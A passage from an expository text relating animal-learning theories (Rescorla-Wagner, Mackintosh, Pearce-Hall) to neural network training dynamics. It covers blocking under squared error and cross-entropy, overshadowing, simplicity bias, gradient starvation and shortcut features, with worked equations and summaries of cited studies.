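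The two rules also differ in the learning rate β. Rescorla and Wagner allowed a higher rate for trials with an outcome than for trials without one, and Hoppe and colleagues give the original values as 0.2 and 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent uses the same η for both. Gluck and Bower say this matters little for most predictions, but it does matter for relative validity. Suppose A, B and X are equally salient and start at zero. After AX+ and BX− training, X ends at 0.33. In the control group, where half the trials of each compound have an outcome, X also averages 0.33 if the rates are equal, but 0.44 if they are 0.2 and 0.1. A linear network under ordinary gradient descent would therefore show no relative validity effect in this example.

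Gluck and Bower also tested whether the rule describes how people classify. Students read the charts of 250 imaginary patients, guessed which of two invented diseases each had, and saw the correct diagnosis. When one disease was much rarer than the other, students overestimated how strongly the rare disease's best symptom pointed to it, as the rule predicted. Explanations based on remembered examples or simple prototypes did not predict this. The task resembles training a classifier more than Kamin's does.

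Minimizing squared error amounts to linear regression, which gives another way to understand blocking. Regression assigns each predictor a coefficient that corrects for its correlation with the others. If A and X always occur together, the data can't determine separate coefficients, and any pair that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. Gradient descent stops at the first such pair it reaches, which is the one closest to the starting weights if the inputs are equally strong. Widrow and Lehr, in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, call the general idea behind such methods the "minimal disturbance principle". After training on A alone, the closest pair gives A nearly all the weight. Blocking in this model therefore reflects the starting weights, which affect the result because the data don't determine a unique solution.

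### Changing the loss

Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. With two possible answers, the network turns its logit z into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and when the correct answer is the one to which p refers, the loss is −log p. Gradient descent then changes each weight by

Δw_i = η (1 − p) x_i.

All the features present still share the error, 1 − p, because p depends on their summed weights. But p reaches 1 only if z is infinite, so the error never falls to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states more generally that regression has solutions with finite weights, whereas classification has none if some weighting of the features gets every training example right.

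Suppose that earlier training has raised A's weight to 4, which gives a probability of 0.982, and that X starts at 0. Both inputs are 1, and there is no other input. Treat training as a continuous process in which each weight rises at the rate 1 − p. When AX+ training begins, X rises at a rate of 0.018, compared with 0.5 in a control where A also starts at 0. Solving the equation gives

z + e^z = z₀ + e^(z₀) + 2t,

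where z₀ is the logit at the start of the compound phase and t is the time since then. X's weight is (z − z₀)/2.

| Time | X after training on A | X in the control | Blocked X as a share of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.77 | 2.64 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 1.81 | 3.80 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 2.95 | 4.95 | 60% |

With small steps, time is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, so at a learning rate of 0.01, time 100 is about 10,000 updates. The same figures hold for two balanced classes if A and X are both 1 in one class and −1 in the other.

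Whether the block fades depends on the measure. At time 100, X alone gives a probability of 68% after blocking and 93% in the control. By time 10,000 these have risen to 95% and 99%, and a test that counted correct answers would find no difference at either time. However, the gap between X's weight in the control and its weight after blocking grows towards 2, half of A's head start, and stays there. Within the blocked network, A's weight stays exactly 4 above X's, so the block fades only relative to the weights, which keep growing.

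A theorem by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, shows that this is not peculiar to two cues. It covers linear classifiers and any data that some set of weights can classify without error. From any starting point, if the steps are small enough, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favor of its correct label, and its direction is called the maximum-margin direction. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of the weights determines the classifier's answers, and the remainder affects that direction less and less as log t grows. Soudry and colleagues note that the starting point therefore does not affect the final direction, unlike in least-squares problems.

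For AX+ training, ŵ is the smallest pair of weights that add up to at least 1, which is ½ for each cue. In the example above, A's weight at late times is about ½ log t + 2.35 and X's is about ½ log t − 1.65. Earlier learning affects only the constants, so under cross-entropy X's share of the total weight approaches one half, whereas under squared error blocking is permanent. The approach is slow because the we
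ights' direction converges to its limit at a rate of about 1/log t. X has 30% of the total at time 10,000 and would reach 40% at about time 240 million.

Overshadowing still occurs after the change of loss. If A is twice as salient as X and neither has been trained before, A's contribution to the logit grows twice as fast as X's throughout training, so X keeps a third of the total. The split is the same under squared error and in the maximum-margin direction. A network could therefore continue to overshadow a weak feature long after the effects of blocking had become unimportant.

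Overexpectation disappears, because a probability can't exceed 1. If A and X each have a weight of 4, together they produce a logit of 8 and an error of 0.0003. Because the error is still positive, both weights rise slightly, whereas the rule for squared error would make them fall. Dawson argues that a network with this kind of output still follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule if we redefine total associative strength as λ times the output. But then strengths no longer simply add and the total can't exceed λ, so the redefined rule doesn't predict overexpectation, which is one of the original rule's best-supported predictions.

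Two common training choices change these conclusions. Label smoothing sets the target probability slightly below 1, for example at 0.9. The error then reaches zero at a logit of 2.2, so once A has a weight of 2.2, X gains no weight from training on the compound, however long it lasts. Contradictory labels have a similar effect on average, provided they are equally common in both phases. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, gradually removes blocking. The same error updates the weights of A and X, but A's weight is larger and decays more, so the difference between them shrinks until they are equal. This also happens under squared error, so blocking is permanent there only without weight decay.

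Whether gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction also depends on the shape of the loss. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove that it does for a large family of losses, including cross-entropy, whose slope shrinks quickly enough as the score rises. This convergence fails for losses whose slope shrinks more slowly.

### Stopping early

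Fine-tuning rarely lasts long enough for these limits to matter. If training stops at time 10, the blocked cue has 11% of the weight it has in the control, and blocking looks almost as strong as it would under squared error. A researcher who found X neglected after a short run could not tell whether the loss made the neglect permanent or training had ended too soon.

Stopping training when the network performs well enough has a stronger effect. If training ends once the probability of the correct answer reaches 0.98, a network with A's weight at 4 already meets the criterion before the compound phase begins, so X's weight does not change. Blocking is then complete, whereas it would have faded with continued training. In the control, training continues until each weight is about 1.95.

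Dawson's simulations show this in practice. His networks had a probability-like output, and training stopped when it came within 0.1 of the target. The added cue's weight was −0.03 in a typical blocked network, which is within the range of its random starting value, and 0.77 in a typical control network. Yet the average response to the added cue alone was similar, at 0.76 in blocked networks and 0.81 in controls. This is because the networks also had a bias, a weight that acts like a cue present on every trial, and the bias alone produced a strong response. Measuring only the output would therefore have made blocking look very small, despite its large effect on the weights. When Dawson added trials with no cues and no outcome, blocking became much clearer in the output.

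Using held-out loss to decide when to stop training can also preserve blocking. Many researchers stop when this loss begins to rise, but Soudry and colleagues show that it can rise while accuracy is still improving, because the network becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes as the weights grow. In one of their image-classification runs, the held-out loss rose from 0.52 after 50 passes through the data to 1.18 after 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended that run before most of the slow changes in the direction of the weights. Soudry and colleagues did not study blocking, but any weakening of a block depends on these changes.

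The choice of optimizer may also affect how long blocking lasts. Adam, a common optimizer for fine-tuning, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. In the two-cue example, this would cancel most of the slowdown. If Adam started afresh in the compound phase, X would take steps of about the same size with an error of 0.018 as with an error of 0.5, and blocking could fade much sooner. Real batches mix many examples, so the result there is harder to predict. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam did not reach the maximum-margin direction on a simple dataset even after two million passes, so we can't rely on their theorem to settle the question for most fine-tuning runs.

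### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that the effects of cues add. A learner that follows it can't learn a task in which the outcome follows A and X separately but never together, since two positive strengths can't add up to zero. Rescorla and Wagner handled such cases by treating the combination as an additional cue with its own strength, and Gluck and Bower borrowed the idea for their network. Deep networks can learn such combinations without being given them as inputs. The weights of their successive layers also multiply together, so a feature's growth depends on its current strength as well as on the shared error.

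It also assumes that each cue has a separate weight. In a language model, two features may share many weights, so training on A can change the response to X before X appears. Suppose that two equally strong cues overlap, so that full training on A alone gives X a strength of 0.4. Under squared error, the compound phase begins with a prediction of 1.4 and lowers X to 0.2. In a control without the initial training on A, X reaches 0.5. Blocking still occurs, but X ends at 0.2 instead of zero, and a researcher might mistake this for something the model learned during the compound phase. Testing X before that phase guards against this mistake.

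The Rescorla-Wagner rule leaves the strength of absent cues unchanged. If A+ training follows AX+ training, A rises from 0.667 to 1 while X stays at 0.333. *Learning to predict* lists backward blocking, in which later training on A alone reduces the response to X, among the rule's failures. Kamin's group with the reversed order of training may be another example. In a network, whether an absent cue keeps its weight depends on how the input represents absence. An input of 0 produces no gradient for X's weight, but an input of −1 does, and A+ training would then lower that weight whenever the error was positive. It is often unclear which coding is closer to how a language model represents a missing tag.

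The order of trials also matters, especially when A and X always appear together in the later phase. Hoppe and colleagues simulated the same blocking trials in different orders. When they mixed A+ and AX+ trials at random, X gained some strength at first and then lost it to A. Under squared error, training on this mixture ends with a weight of 1 for A and 0 for X, whatever the starting weights, because the AX+ trials fix only the sum of the two weights and the A+ trials fix A's. Cross-entropy has the same maximum-margin direction for this mixture, so X's share of the weight tends towards zero, instead of towards one half as it does with AX+ trials alone. A fine-tuning run that keeps some examples from the first phase could therefore maintain blocking that would otherwise fade.

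## Strong cues and weak cues: overshadowing in deep networks

The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the more salient of two cues the larger share of the associative strength, but the salience values have to come from outside the rule. Kamin could lower the salience of a noise by turning down its volume. The nearest counterpart in a network is a feature's availability, or how easy it is to use. A network's reliance on a feature also depends on predictivity, so an experiment has to vary the two separately. In overshadowing, A and X predict the outcome equally well, so which one the network relies on more depends on their availability.

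### When availability outweighs predictivity

Hermann and colleagues built datasets with a core feature that agreed with the label in 90% of examples and a shortcut that agreed equally often or less. They scaled up the shortcut to make it more available. After training on 3,200 examples, each network classified 900 test points spread evenly over all combinations of the two features, including those where the features pointed to different answers. Its reliance on the shortcut was how closely its answers followed the shortcut, minus how closely they followed the core feature. Even the best possible classifier makes some use of an imperfect feature, so the researchers subtracted its reliance:

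bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks favored the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they favored the more available feature even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers, and it was much larger when the hidden units applied a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

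The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colors carried the two features, and an 18-layer image network relied more on whichever shape was larger. In photographs of birds, the background influenced the network more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its color helped the network recognize birds shown against the wrong background.

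Their mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer ReLU networks gives a condition for favoring the more available feature A over X:

a_A μ_A > a_X μ_X.

Here a is the scale of a feature in the input and μ measures how well the feature separates the classes (about 1.28 for a feature with 90% predictivity and 1.04 for one with 85%). A shortcut that is right 85% of the time would therefore need only 1.24 times the scale of a core feature that is right 90% of the time. The analysis uses several approximations, and it gives the direction of the bias but not its size in a trained network.

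Linear models can show overshadowing, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule does, even though Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in the linear models they tested. Their features sometimes disagreed with each other and with the label, so the data determined the best weight for each feature, and a linear model could learn those weights whatever the features' scale. When A and X always appear together, the data don't determine how to divide the weight between them, so the division depends on their salience. The result from Hermann and colleagues therefore shows only that a difference in scale need not distort how a linear model uses imperfect features.

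A feature's availability also depends on how complicated a rule the network needs to use it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the overshadowing design, because each feature was enough to predict the label. A single threshold on the simplest feature separated the classes, while the complex features needed several thresholds because the classes alternated in bands. One network was trained on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Scrambling all the complex features in the test data left its performance perfect, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.

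Researchers call this preference simplicity bias, though they define simplicity in different ways. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) define the bias as the network's output depending on only a few directions in input space. They proved that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, networks with one hidden layer depend mainly on the single direction that boundary uses, no matter how many other, more complex features are present.

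The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not easily produce such complete dominance. If each of the 249 complex features were a tenth as salient as the simple one, together they would still gain 96% of the associative strength.

### Why depth sharpens the competition

In a network with more than one layer, a feature's strength is a product of weights, and this changes how it grows. Suppose that cue i has the value s_i when present and reaches the output through two weights of its own, w_i and then a_i. Its strength is

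V_i = a_i w_i s_i,

and the prediction is the sum of the strengths. With squared error and very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

dw_i/dt = a_i s_i e and da_i/dt = w_i s_i e,

where e is the shared prediction error. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the strength changes at the rate

dV_i/dt = s_i² (a_i² + w_i²) e = 2 s_i V_i e.

Writing α_i for 2s_i gives

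dV_i/dt = α_i V_i e.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule has the same form without the V_i on the right. The extra factor means that a strong feature grows faster than a weak one because it is already strong, as savings do under compound interest. Since A and X share the same error, we can eliminate it from their two equations and integrate:

V_A / V_A0 = (V_X / V_X0)^(α_A/α_X),

where V_A0 and V_X0 are the starting strengths. If A's growth rate is twice X's, A has quadrupled by the time X has doubled, and by the time X has grown tenfold, A has grown a hundredfold.

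Training stops when the strengths add up to 1. If A's growth rate is twice X's and both cues start at 0.01, A ends at 0.905 and X at 0.095. Smaller starting strengths make the split more uneven, because both cues have further to grow before the error disappears.

| Rule and starting strength | A at end | X at end |
|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner, 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Two layers, 0.1 | 0.730 | 0.270 |
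| Two layers, 0.01 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| Two layers, 0.001 | 0.969 | 0.031 |
| Two layers, 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

A third layer makes growth proportional to V_i to the power 4/3 instead of V_i. With the same growth rates and starting strengths of 0.01, the final strengths are 0.956 and 0.044, which fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that depth increases the bias. Multiplicative growth also makes Shah and colleagues' result less surprising. If 249 complex features and one simple feature all start at 0.0001, and the simple one grows ten times as fast, the complex features end with about 6% of the total strength, instead of the 96% they would have if growth did not depend on current strength.

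The relation between V_A and V_X doesn't depend on the size of the error, so it also holds under cross-entropy. With two layers and starting strengths of 0.01, X's share falls from 4.4% when the logit reaches 5 to 3.1% when it reaches 10, instead of staying at a third. X's strength still grows, but A's grows faster.

Two assumptions limit how far this derivation applies. One is that the weights start small. If they are already large compared with the change that training requires, V_i on the right-hand side hardly varies, and the equation reduces to the Rescorla-Wagner rule with α_iV_i0 as the salience. Fine-tuning may often be closer to this case because it begins with trained weights. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that when the weights start small, a few hidden units come to govern the network's behavior. It also offers the hypothesis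 that training a network to a very low loss may strengthen this bias and make later fine-tuning harder.

The other assumption is that each cue has its own path to the output. In an ordinary linear network with a hidden layer, every hidden unit receives both cues. When A and X always appear together, each unit's weights for them change in proportion to s_A and s_X. If the weights start near zero, the final strengths are in the ratio s_A² to s_X², as they would be without the hidden layer. If s_A is 2 and s_X is 1, A ends with 0.8 of the total strength and X with 0.2. With separate paths and all weights starting at 0.1, the split is 0.93 and 0.07. Depth therefore sharpens the competition only if different parts of the network handle different features, which nonlinear units make possible.

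### Gradient starvation

An earlier explanation for the neglect of weak features depends on the shared error alone. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that a network trained on brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats used only brightness to classify them. The paper introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the mechanism. Once a network can classify an example by one feature, that example produces little gradient for learning the others.

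Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) made the idea precise in *Gradient Starvation*. They began with two classes of points that curve around each other on a plane. In one version, a slight shift opened a narrow gap, so that a vertical line could separate the classes. A network with 500 hidden units used only the points' horizontal position and placed its boundary very close to some of them. Without the gap, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the gap was present, longer training, weight decay and the Adam optimizer did not make the network learn the curve.

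To prove a general result, they treated the network's output as a linear function of its weights, an approximation that becomes accurate for very wide networks. They could then divide the training data mathematically into separate features, each with a strength s_j. These features are directions in a matrix of gradients and need not correspond to anything a person would recognize, such as brightness. At the end of training with cross-entropy and weight decay, the network's response to feature j is

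z_j = (s_j² / κ) Σ_i u_ij e_i,

where κ is the amount of weight decay, u_ij is the weight of feature j in example i, and e_i is the error that remains on that example.

The sum shows how one feature starves another. If feature 1 becomes stronger, the network fits the examples that contain it more closely, and their errors shrink. Feature 2 has its own strength, s_2, but it depends on the same errors wherever the two features share examples, so its response shrinks too. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that for two slightly overlapping features with s_1 greater than s_2,

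dz_2 / d(s_1²) < 0.

This inequality is close to a definition of overshadowing, except that it compares a stronger competitor with a weaker one, not the competitor's presence with its absence. The Rescorla-Wagner rule has the same property, since X's share falls as A becomes more salient. The theorem therefore extends this consequence of shared error to cross-entropy. But it treats the network as linear in its weights, so it leaves out multiplicative growth. Gradient starvation and multiplicative growth can separately cause a network to underuse a weak feature, and both may operate in the same network.

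Pezeshki and colleagues also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits. In the linear approximation, the final error on each example then no longer depends on the other examples or on the strengths of the features. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary despite the gap.

Whether the remedy would prevent overshadowing depends on the data. The points in the curved task lie at different distances from the gap, so horizontal position alone does not give them all a suitable logit. But if A and X are equally present in every example, A alone can produce the logit that the penalty favors. In the linear two-cue model of the previous section, the penalty would stop both weights from growing, but X would still have a third of the total.

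### A shortcut that delays a better feature

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that features compete in a nonlinear network, without using the linear approximation. Each example in their task is a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether the first two bits differ, a rule known as XOR. Neither bit alone helps predict the label. A third bit is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction q of the examples, and the remaining bits are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and learns by gradient descent, using a small batch of new random examples at each step.

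At first, the weights for both the shortcut and the XOR rule grow roughly in proportion to their current size, as in the two-layer derivation. Their growth rates are similar, but the shortcut gets an early push about √d times larger. In the derivation, cues with equal growth rates keep the ratio of their starting strengths, so with 100 bits a tenfold head start alone would produce a split of 0.909 and 0.091. In the proof, the shortcut then further suppresses learning of the XOR rule. As the network becomes confident in the shortcut's answers, the error on most examples nearly disappears, leaving little from which to learn XOR.

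An earlier proof established how long this kind of network takes to learn XOR without a shortcut, which provides the X+ control needed to show overshadowing. When a shortcut is available, a network trained for a comparable number of steps relies on it almost completely. As d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on those where it is wrong.

This result applies only if q is much smaller than 1/log d, so exceptions to the shortcut must be rare. When exceptions are more common, the errors on them eventually stop the shortcut from growing and may even weaken it. In simulations with 100 bits and enough exceptions, several hidden units began to learn XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly. For a simplified network with a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated the rate at which XOR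 grows once the shortcut is established:

R = 2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q).

The rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. If a dataset has few exceptions, removing most of them could therefore greatly delay learning of the better feature.

The factor 2q(1 − q) is the average error that remains after the network has made the best possible use of the shortcut. At that point, the network assigns probability 1 − q to the answer the shortcut predicts, so its error is q on examples where the shortcut is right and 1 − q on the exceptions. Before any learning, the average error would be one half. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) used the same reasoning in *Complexity Matters* to show that a learned shortcut reduces the gradient for the core feature to 4q(1 − q) of its original size, which is 36% with 10% exceptions and 4% with 1%.

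They also measured the delay by counting how many passes through the training data a network needed to learn the core feature, and they ran a control in which the other feature did not correlate with the label. The features were parities, which depend on whether the number of bits with a certain value is odd or even, and a parity over more bits is harder to learn. The network took longer to learn the core feature when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable, and even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. Raising the shortcut's reliability had little effect up to a threshold, after which the delay increased sharply. Even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

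In these experiments, overshadowing therefore delays learning of the core feature but need not prevent it permanently, as long as the shortcut sometimes fails. A short fine-tuning run could end before the network learns the core feature. If the shortcut never fails (q = 0), the remaining gradient for the core feature vanishes as the network's predicted probability for the correct answer approaches 1.

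Qiu and colleagues found that different hidden units learned the two features. In one experiment, the shortcut was the parity of 4 bits and the core feature was the parity of 10. Some units concentrated their weights on the shortcut's bits and kept them there, while others gradually developed large weights on the core feature's bits. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw a similar division in their simulations. In image networks, where it is harder to tell what a unit responds to, Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer to predict each feature separately and found that very few units had large weights for both.

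This supports the two-layer derivation's assumption of separate paths, at least late in training. However, the features in the parity experiments also occupied separate input bits, which may have made the division easier, whereas a language model has to learn a passage's tone and content from the same words. The units devoted to the shortcut also tended to survive after the network had learned the core feature, so a network can still represent a feature it does not rely on.

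### How much data it takes to change features

If the shortcut is imperfect, more training examples can tip the balance towards a better but more complex feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as data compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N training examples in as few bits as possible. You could first describe a rule for predicting the labels, at a cost of L bits, and then correct its mistakes, at an average cost of ℓ bits per example. The total is

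L + Nℓ.

A simple rule has a small L, but if it makes more mistakes, its ℓ is larger. A learner that minimizes the total should switch from a simple feature A to a complex feature X when the number of examples reaches

N = (L_X − L_A) / (ℓ_A − ℓ_X).

Suppose that A is right 75% of the time, which makes ℓ_A about 0.81 bits, and that X is always right. If the rule for X takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the switch should happen at about 1,230 examples. In a true overshadowing design, A and X are equally predictive, so the denominator is zero. The switch never happens because additional AX+ examples add no more bits under the simpler rule than under the rule for X.

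Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The network classified each digit as below 5 or not, and the digit's color also predicted the answer, though less reliably. To estimate the description cost of a feature, they trained networks on data in which only that feature predicted the answer and measured how many examples the networks needed to learn it. They then trained new networks on the full task with different amounts of data and recorded the amount at which scrambling the digits began to hurt accuracy more than scrambling the colors. Across their experiments, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

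This is a good answer to Hoppe and colleagues' worry about circular measures of salience, because the researchers measured each feature alone and used the result to predict what happened when the features competed. The networks were small, though, and started from random weights. Near the switching point they used both features to some extent, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

More training data did not always lead networks to use the feature a researcher would want. In another version, the digit's shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Each image also had a pattern of pixels along its edge that showed which of two color codes applied, and a network that memorized 100 such patterns could combine them with color to predict the label perfectly. Networks relied on the digit's shape when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the patterns and color when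 they had more.

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) varied predictivity and availability using parity features. Each feature was a string of bits, about half of which determined the label, and the network had to discover which half. Longer strings made a feature less available, and random errors in the labels made it less predictive. Paren compared transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with plain multilayer networks.

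The experiment most relevant to overshadowing set one perfectly predictive feature against five weak ones, each right 60% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, both types of network fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in most conditions they failed to use the strong feature once it was 10 or more bits long. Without the weak features, both had reliably learned perfectly predictive strings of 16 bits from the same number of examples, even though Paren trained them for only a tenth as many steps.

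This resembles overshadowing, except that the networks could still learn the strong feature at 12 bits when the weak features were only 2 bits long, and so most available. In overshadowing, more available competitors should have suppressed the strong feature more. Perhaps longer weak features did harm by giving the networks more random bits with which to memorize the training examples. A control with the same number of extra bits, unrelated to the label, would separate this effect from competition.

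In a simpler test with two features, one had 8 bits and was right 85% of the time, while the length and reliability of the other varied. With 80,000 or more examples, both types of network learned to use the better feature in every condition, but the transformer needed longer training as the dataset grew. When Paren fixed the number of training steps, a larger and more varied dataset could worsen the transformer's result. For a single 18-bit feature, its test accuracy was 76% with 8,000 examples and 50%, or chance, with 80,000. Longer training on the larger dataset raised accuracy to 100%. A researcher who adds data to weaken a shortcut may therefore see no benefit without also adding training steps.

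### Where availability differs from salience

A rat's senses largely determine how salient a tone is before training begins, but an input feature has no comparable fixed salience for neural networks. In Paren's experiments, transformers coped better than multilayer networks with unreliable features but worse with long ones, so which of two features was more available could depend on the network. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so architecture alone may not explain the difference. This makes availability even harder to predict before training, because each of these choices might affect it.

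The starting weights also matter. In the two-layer table, reducing them lowered X's final strength from 0.270 to 0.010 with the same cues. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn by building part of them into the weights, so a network could switch to them with less fine-tuning data. Researchers should therefore measure a feature's availability in the model they plan to fine-tune, since a value from another model may not apply.

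Networks and people also differ in which features they rely on. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and an image network to sort unfamiliar figures into five categories. Each figure consisted of colored patches, and its overall shape indicated its category. So did a second feature, which differed between experiments: the location of one patch, the color of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the color of the whole figure. In the first three cases, people relied on shape and did no better than chance (20%) when only the other feature was available. This remained true even when shape was present in only 80% of the training images and the other feature was in all of them. The network relied mainly on the features that people overlooked, and more so when those features became more predictive.

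People neglected these features, which looks like overshadowing by shape, but Malhotra and colleagues also trained new groups on each feature without a consistent shape.

| Feature | People's use of it when shape was equally predictive | People's accuracy after training without shape |
|---|---|---|
| Color of the whole figure | 13 of 25 relied on it | 98.7% |
| Average patch size | Chance | 52.4% |
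| Color of one segment | Chance | 21.5% |
| Location of one patch | Chance | 17.5% |

Patch size fits the definition of overshadowing because people could learn it to some extent when shape was not competing with it. Generalization decrement is an unlikely explanation. When a test figure kept its shape but had the patch size of another category, people followed shape just as accurately, which suggests they had learned little about size. The color of the whole figure also fits the definition for the 12 people who relied on shape instead.

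Overshadowing does not explain why people failed to learn the color of one segment or the location of one patch, since they failed even without competition. Telling them what to look for, giving them more time and offering a larger bonus did not help. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that tracking these details demands too much of working memory. The network learned all four features when it was trained on them without shape.

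Earlier experience also constrained people more than it did the network. Malhotra and colleagues pretrained a copy of the network on images designed to make it rely on shape. It then used shape more in the new task, but still preferred another feature when that feature was more predictive, even when they froze all but the last of its 50 layers. People continued to rely on shape even when a better predictor was clearly visible.

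## Earlier learning: blocking, attention and learned irrelevance

In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, people kept sorting figures by shape even when a better predictor was visible. Their earlier learning could explain this in two ways. They may already have predicted most answers correctly from shape, leaving little error to learn from. Or a lifetime of recognizing objects may have taught them to ignore details such as the color of one patch. This loss of associability would make them learn slowly about such details however often they were wrong. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain only the first possibility, because its salience values never change.

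These two causes of neglect call for different remedies in fine-tuning. If a model neglects a feature because it already predicts the target without it, examples that the model gets wrong will restart learning. But those examples may have little effect at first if the model hardly represents the feature any more.

### Two theories of attention

In 1975 the British psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals learn to attend to the best available predictor. *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness* gives his equations. The strength of cue A changes by

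ΔV_A = θ α_A (λ − V_A),

where θ is a learning rate that depends on the outcome and α_A is the attention the animal pays to A. Attention changes after each trial:

α_A rises if |λ − V_A| < |λ − V_r|, and falls otherwise.

V_r is the summed strength of the other cues present. A cue therefore gains attention if it predicts the outcome better than those cues do together, and loses attention if it predicts the outcome equally well or worse.

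Each cue has its own error in this theory, so training A doesn't reduce the error for X. In the earlier example, five A+ trials raised A to 0.922. If θ is 1 and X's attention is 0.2, X's error on the first AX+ trial is still 1, so X gains 0.2, as it would beside an untrained cue. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, it would gain only 0.016. But attention to X falls after that trial because A is the better predictor, so the animal learns less and less about X on later trials. *The fate of redundant cues* notes that a cue also gains attention when its companions are poorer predictors.

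John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall started from the opposite intuition, that an animal has no need to study a cue whose consequences it already knows. In the model that Pearce and Hall (1980) set out in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*, a cue loses associability when the animal accurately predicts what follows it. The associability of A on trial n is

α_A(n) = |λ − V_T| on trial n − 1,

where V_T is the summed strength of all the cues present. *The ecology of human fear* reports that activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, follows this quantity in both rodents and people. When the outcome occurs, A's strength grows by

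ΔV_A = S_A α_A λ,

where S_A is the cue's physical intensity. The current error doesn't appear in this equation. Surprise affects learning only through associability, and only from the next trial onwards. In the blocking example, X is new on the first AX+ trial, so the animal learns about it normally. The outcome on that trial is hardly surprising, however, so X's associability drops to 0.078 and learning almost stops.

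| Theory | Learning about X on the first AX+ trial after A+ training | Cues that animals later learn about fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner | Already reduced | Physically salient cues |
| Mackintosh | Normal | The best predictors |
| Pearce-Hall | Normal | Cues with surprising consequences |

Both attention theories fit Kamin's finding that blocked rats learned about the light only on the first compound trial. The Rescorla-Wagner rule fits it nearly as well, so the timing alone can't distinguish the rule from the attention theories. That would require comparing rats with and without the earlier noise training after a single compound trial.

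Under all three theories, one new cue cannot weaken learning about another the first time they are paired with the outcome, so overshadowing after a single trial is a problem for them. Sosa and Treviño describe experiments by James and Wagner in which rats received a single shock after a compound of cues and then feared each cue less than the compound. This may have been generalization decrement rather than competition, because each cue alone differed from the trained compound.

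Mackintosh's theory and the Pearce-Hall model disagree most clearly about a cue that is only sometimes followed by an outcome. In the Pearce-Hall model, the cue keeps its associability because the animal remains uncertain about what will follow. Mackintosh's theory holds that the animal comes to pay less attention to the cue whenever a more reliable predictor accompanies it.

There is evidence for both theories. According to *Effects of Outcome Predictability on Human Learning*, people learn faster about cues that predicted important events in an earlier task, which psychologists call the learned predictiveness effect. By contrast, Sosa and Treviño describe experiments by Pearson and colleagues in which a distracting cue drew people's gaze more strongly if it signaled a reward only some of the time, even when the more certain alternative was worth more on average. *Uncertainty and Predictiveness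 Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning* suggests that the theories may describe separate processes, and several hybrid models include both.

One hybrid, by Esber and Haselgrove, makes the acquired part of a cue's salience proportional to

V + V̄,

where V is the strength of its link to the outcome and V̄ the strength of its link to the surprising absence of the outcome. A reliable cue has a high V. An unreliable one builds up both, so it can become at least as salient.

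### Learning to ignore a cue

Blocking alone can't show that associability changes, because a small prediction error would also produce blocking. Psychologists have better evidence from procedures in which the animal first encounters cue X and later receives a surprising outcome.

In latent inhibition, an animal repeatedly encounters X and nothing follows. When X later signals food or shock, the animal learns this more slowly than an animal new to X. In learned irrelevance, both X and the outcome occur in the first phase, but X does not predict when the outcome will come, and later learning about X is again slow.

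| Effect | Earlier phase | Later phase | Error when the later phase begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A+ | AX+ | Small |
| Latent inhibition | X with no outcome | X+ | Large |
| Learned irrelevance | X and the outcome, unrelated | X+ | Large |

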